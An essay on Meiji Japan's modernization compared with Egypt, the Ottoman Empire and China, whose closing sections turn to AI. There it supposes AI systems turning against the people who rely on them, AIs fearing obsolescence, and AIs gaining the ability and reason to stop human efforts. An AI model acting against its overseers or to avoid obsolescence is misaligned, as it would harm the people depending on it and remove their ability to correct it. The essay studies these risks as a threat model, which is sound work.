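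The land tax let Japan pay for most of the reforms itself. Its government borrowed £1 million in London in 1870, largely for a railway, and £2.4 million in 1873, then took no new foreign loans until the late 1890s. By 1884 it was raising about eight times as much tax per person as China, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025).

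Foreign governments gave up their separate courts in Japan in 1899, after Japan had introduced Western-style legal codes and won a war against China. Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911. It had built most of its early industry before then, so low tariffs can't be the main reason Egypt and the Ottoman Empire failed to catch up. The ban on monopolies probably hurt Ali more than low tariffs did, since his whole system depended on monopolies.

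### Size, distance and outside intervention

Rulers in Japan, the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Iran and China all tried to modernize, but only Japan achieved lasting economic growth (Pseudoerasmus 2014, *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*).

Koyama and colleagues think size helps explain why Japan did better than China. In their model, a government's strength fades with distance from its base. If enemies threaten from one side, the government can put its base near that frontier, as China did at Beijing when its main enemies were nomads to the north. In the nineteenth century China faced Russia by land and Western navies by sea. A single central government then had to be strong enough to reach both frontiers.

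Suppose a country needs a strength of 4 at each threatened frontier, and strength falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the base. Building a government of strength *M* costs *M*² plus a fixed 10.

| | Cost with one government | Cost with two |
|---|---|---|
| **10 units long, threatened from one side** | 26 | 36 |
| **10 units long, threatened from both sides** | 91 | 52 |
| **2 units long, threatened from both sides** | 35 | 52 |

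When the second threat appears, the large country does better with two governments and the small one with one. In the large country, two governments of strength 4 at opposite ends would also leave nobody able to carry out reforms in the middle fifth. China's court let its provinces raise their own armies and taxes in the 1850s, but it feared losing control and kept hesitating over reform. In 1911, provincial assemblies that the court had recently created helped bring it down.

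The Ottoman Empire fits this account fairly well, since it was large and had enemies on several sides. Egypt is harder to fit, because nearly all Egyptians lived along the Nile and Ali centralized power long before Japan did. Koyama and colleagues add that some countries, such as Korea and Vietnam, were too small to resist, and perhaps Egypt was as well. But unless someone sets the size limits in advance, the model can explain almost any failure by saying the country was too large or too small.

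What a country could already do before the crisis also mattered. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that rulers of large realms could not watch their officials closely, so they kept taxes low and government small to stop officials from extorting too much from people. Japan's domains were small enough to govern more thoroughly. The leaders of 1868 therefore inherited many experienced administrators, although they had worked for separate lords.

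Egypt's failure owes more to outside intervention. By strengthening his army, Ali caused the kind of power shift that can lead to preventive war, and four stronger states stopped him while they still could. He had also attacked the Ottoman Empire, which they wanted to preserve, close to Britain's route to India. Japan was further from Europe, and the Western powers cared more about trade with China than with Japan. Japan also fought no major foreign war until 1894, when it went to war with China. It won, and Russia, France and Germany then made it return a peninsula it had gained, but nobody limited its army. Britain, which wanted help against Russia, became its ally in 1902.

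### Teaching a country to use new machines

Juhász and colleagues focus on how Japan learned to use foreign technology. They find that in 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. They counted only 71 in Arabic, but they used an international catalogue because they found no suitable national one, so the real number was probably higher, though still small. Readers of Japanese were not much better off than readers of Arabic.

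Translators also lacked words for things such as railways and telegraphs. In the 1850s, an adviser to the lord of Satsuma had to wait a year for an English book on cotton spinning to be translated into Dutch, which he could read. The shogun's government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to write dictionaries, and the new government continued the work. Translators built technical terms from familiar Chinese characters, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". At least 74% of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government at some point. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

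Japan's manufactured exports rose soon afterwards, from about 20% of all exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896. Other things also changed in those years, including a fall in the value of silver that made Japanese goods cheaper abroad, so Juhász and colleagues compare industries. They measure how closely the wording of each industry's manuals resembles British patents from 1780 to 1852, which shows roughly how much that industry could learn from British inventions. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure. This pattern appears only after the books became available, and not in other Asian countries. Translation probably wasn't enough by itself, but a general boom would not easily produce the same result.

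Schools helped people use the books. By 1890, 91% of boys and 72% of girls in Japan were enrolled in elementary school. Ali also founded schools and sent students to France, but he mostly wanted officers and technicians. He had much less interest in educating the farmers he conscripted.

The Japanese government also hired about 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers, who stayed for about four years on average. One official said that Japan should bring home "a live machine" with each dead one, meaning somebody who could teach people to use it.

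### What the modernizers did to their neighbours

Japan soon used its new strength as the Western powers had used theirs. In 1876 it made Korea sign a treaty that exempted Japanese residents from trial in Korean courts, although Japan was still trying to end the same exemption for Westerners at home. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

Ali had done something similar much earlier, invading Sudan in 1820 mainly to capture men for his army. Fahmy reports that of 20,000 enslaved people who reached Aswan, in southern Egypt, only 3,000 were still alive in 1824. A state that modernizes to protect itself may therefore endanger weaker peoples nearby.

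### Whether people could keep up with AI

A country that is behind in AI can try to follow Japan's example by hiring foreign engineers, sending students abroad and building its own data centres. Much of what it needs to know is in published research, though making advanced chips takes skills that are hard to learn by reading. Even if it caught up with other countries, it would still have to deal with AIs that might become more capable than any of their makers.

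Japan bought its early battleships from Britain but sailed them with Japanese crews, and it learned to build its own. The last large warship it ordered from a British yard, the battlecruiser *Kongō*, entered service in 1913, and Japanese yards built its three sister ships. People who adopt AI to guard their computers, plan their defences or watch other AIs also become stronger, but they rely on systems from which they may need protection. If those systems turned against them, people could lose their defences and gain an enemy at the same time.

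Some uses of AI leave people less dependent than others. A vaccine still works if the AI that designed it is switched off, and people can test it before using it. They can also keep using a program that AI repaired, or a machine they know how to maintain. But defenders in a fast-moving cyberattack may need new advice from AI every minute and have no time to check it. People would gain the most lasting protection from AI's help if they insisted on results they could understand and use by themselves.

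Another possibility is to upgrade people. Assadi's case for property rights relies on AIs expecting to become obsolete, and AIs sure of endless upgrades would have less to fear. On AXRP, he asked why people could not then be upgraded too and keep doing useful work.

Filan doubted that human brains would be as easy to upgrade as AI. Engineers could design an AI with parts that are simple to replace, but the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi thought a digital copy of a human brain would have many of the same advantages as an AI, and Filan agreed that such a copy would still be human. But he said that copying a brain onto a computer would not make its design any easier to improve. He called his argument very speculative, partly because developers have so far mostly made AIs bigger and more confusing.

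Filan's doubt is a serious problem for Assadi, because if AIs are much easier to upgrade than people, AIs may stop fearing obsolescence while people still become obsolete. Technology is also a long way from letting people upgrade themselves. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map would not be enough to make a working copy. AI might greatly speed up this research, but people would then be relying on very capable AIs in order to keep up with them.

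Upgrades to human minds might not reach everyone either. Japan's farmers paid for much of its modernization, which led to an empire that ruled over Koreans and Taiwanese people. People who could afford to improve their minds might gain a similar advantage over those who could not.

Time may be an even bigger obstacle. Japan took 41 years after the treaties of 1858 to end foreign courts on its soil, and 53 to regain control of its tariffs. In the 1880s a Japanese mill owner could still profit from British inventions that were at least thirty years old. If AIs improved greatly every few months, much of what people learned about them would be out of date before it could help.

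But Japan didn't need to catch up with Britain to become secure. In 1911 its income per person was still less than a third of Britain's, but conquering it would have been extremely expensive. People might likewise stay safe without matching AI in everything, if they could ensure that AIs would lose more than they gained by attacking. They would have to reach that point before AIs had both the ability and a reason to stop them. In Egypt, Muhammad Ali had eighteen years between conscripting his first soldiers and receiving the four powers' ultimatum.
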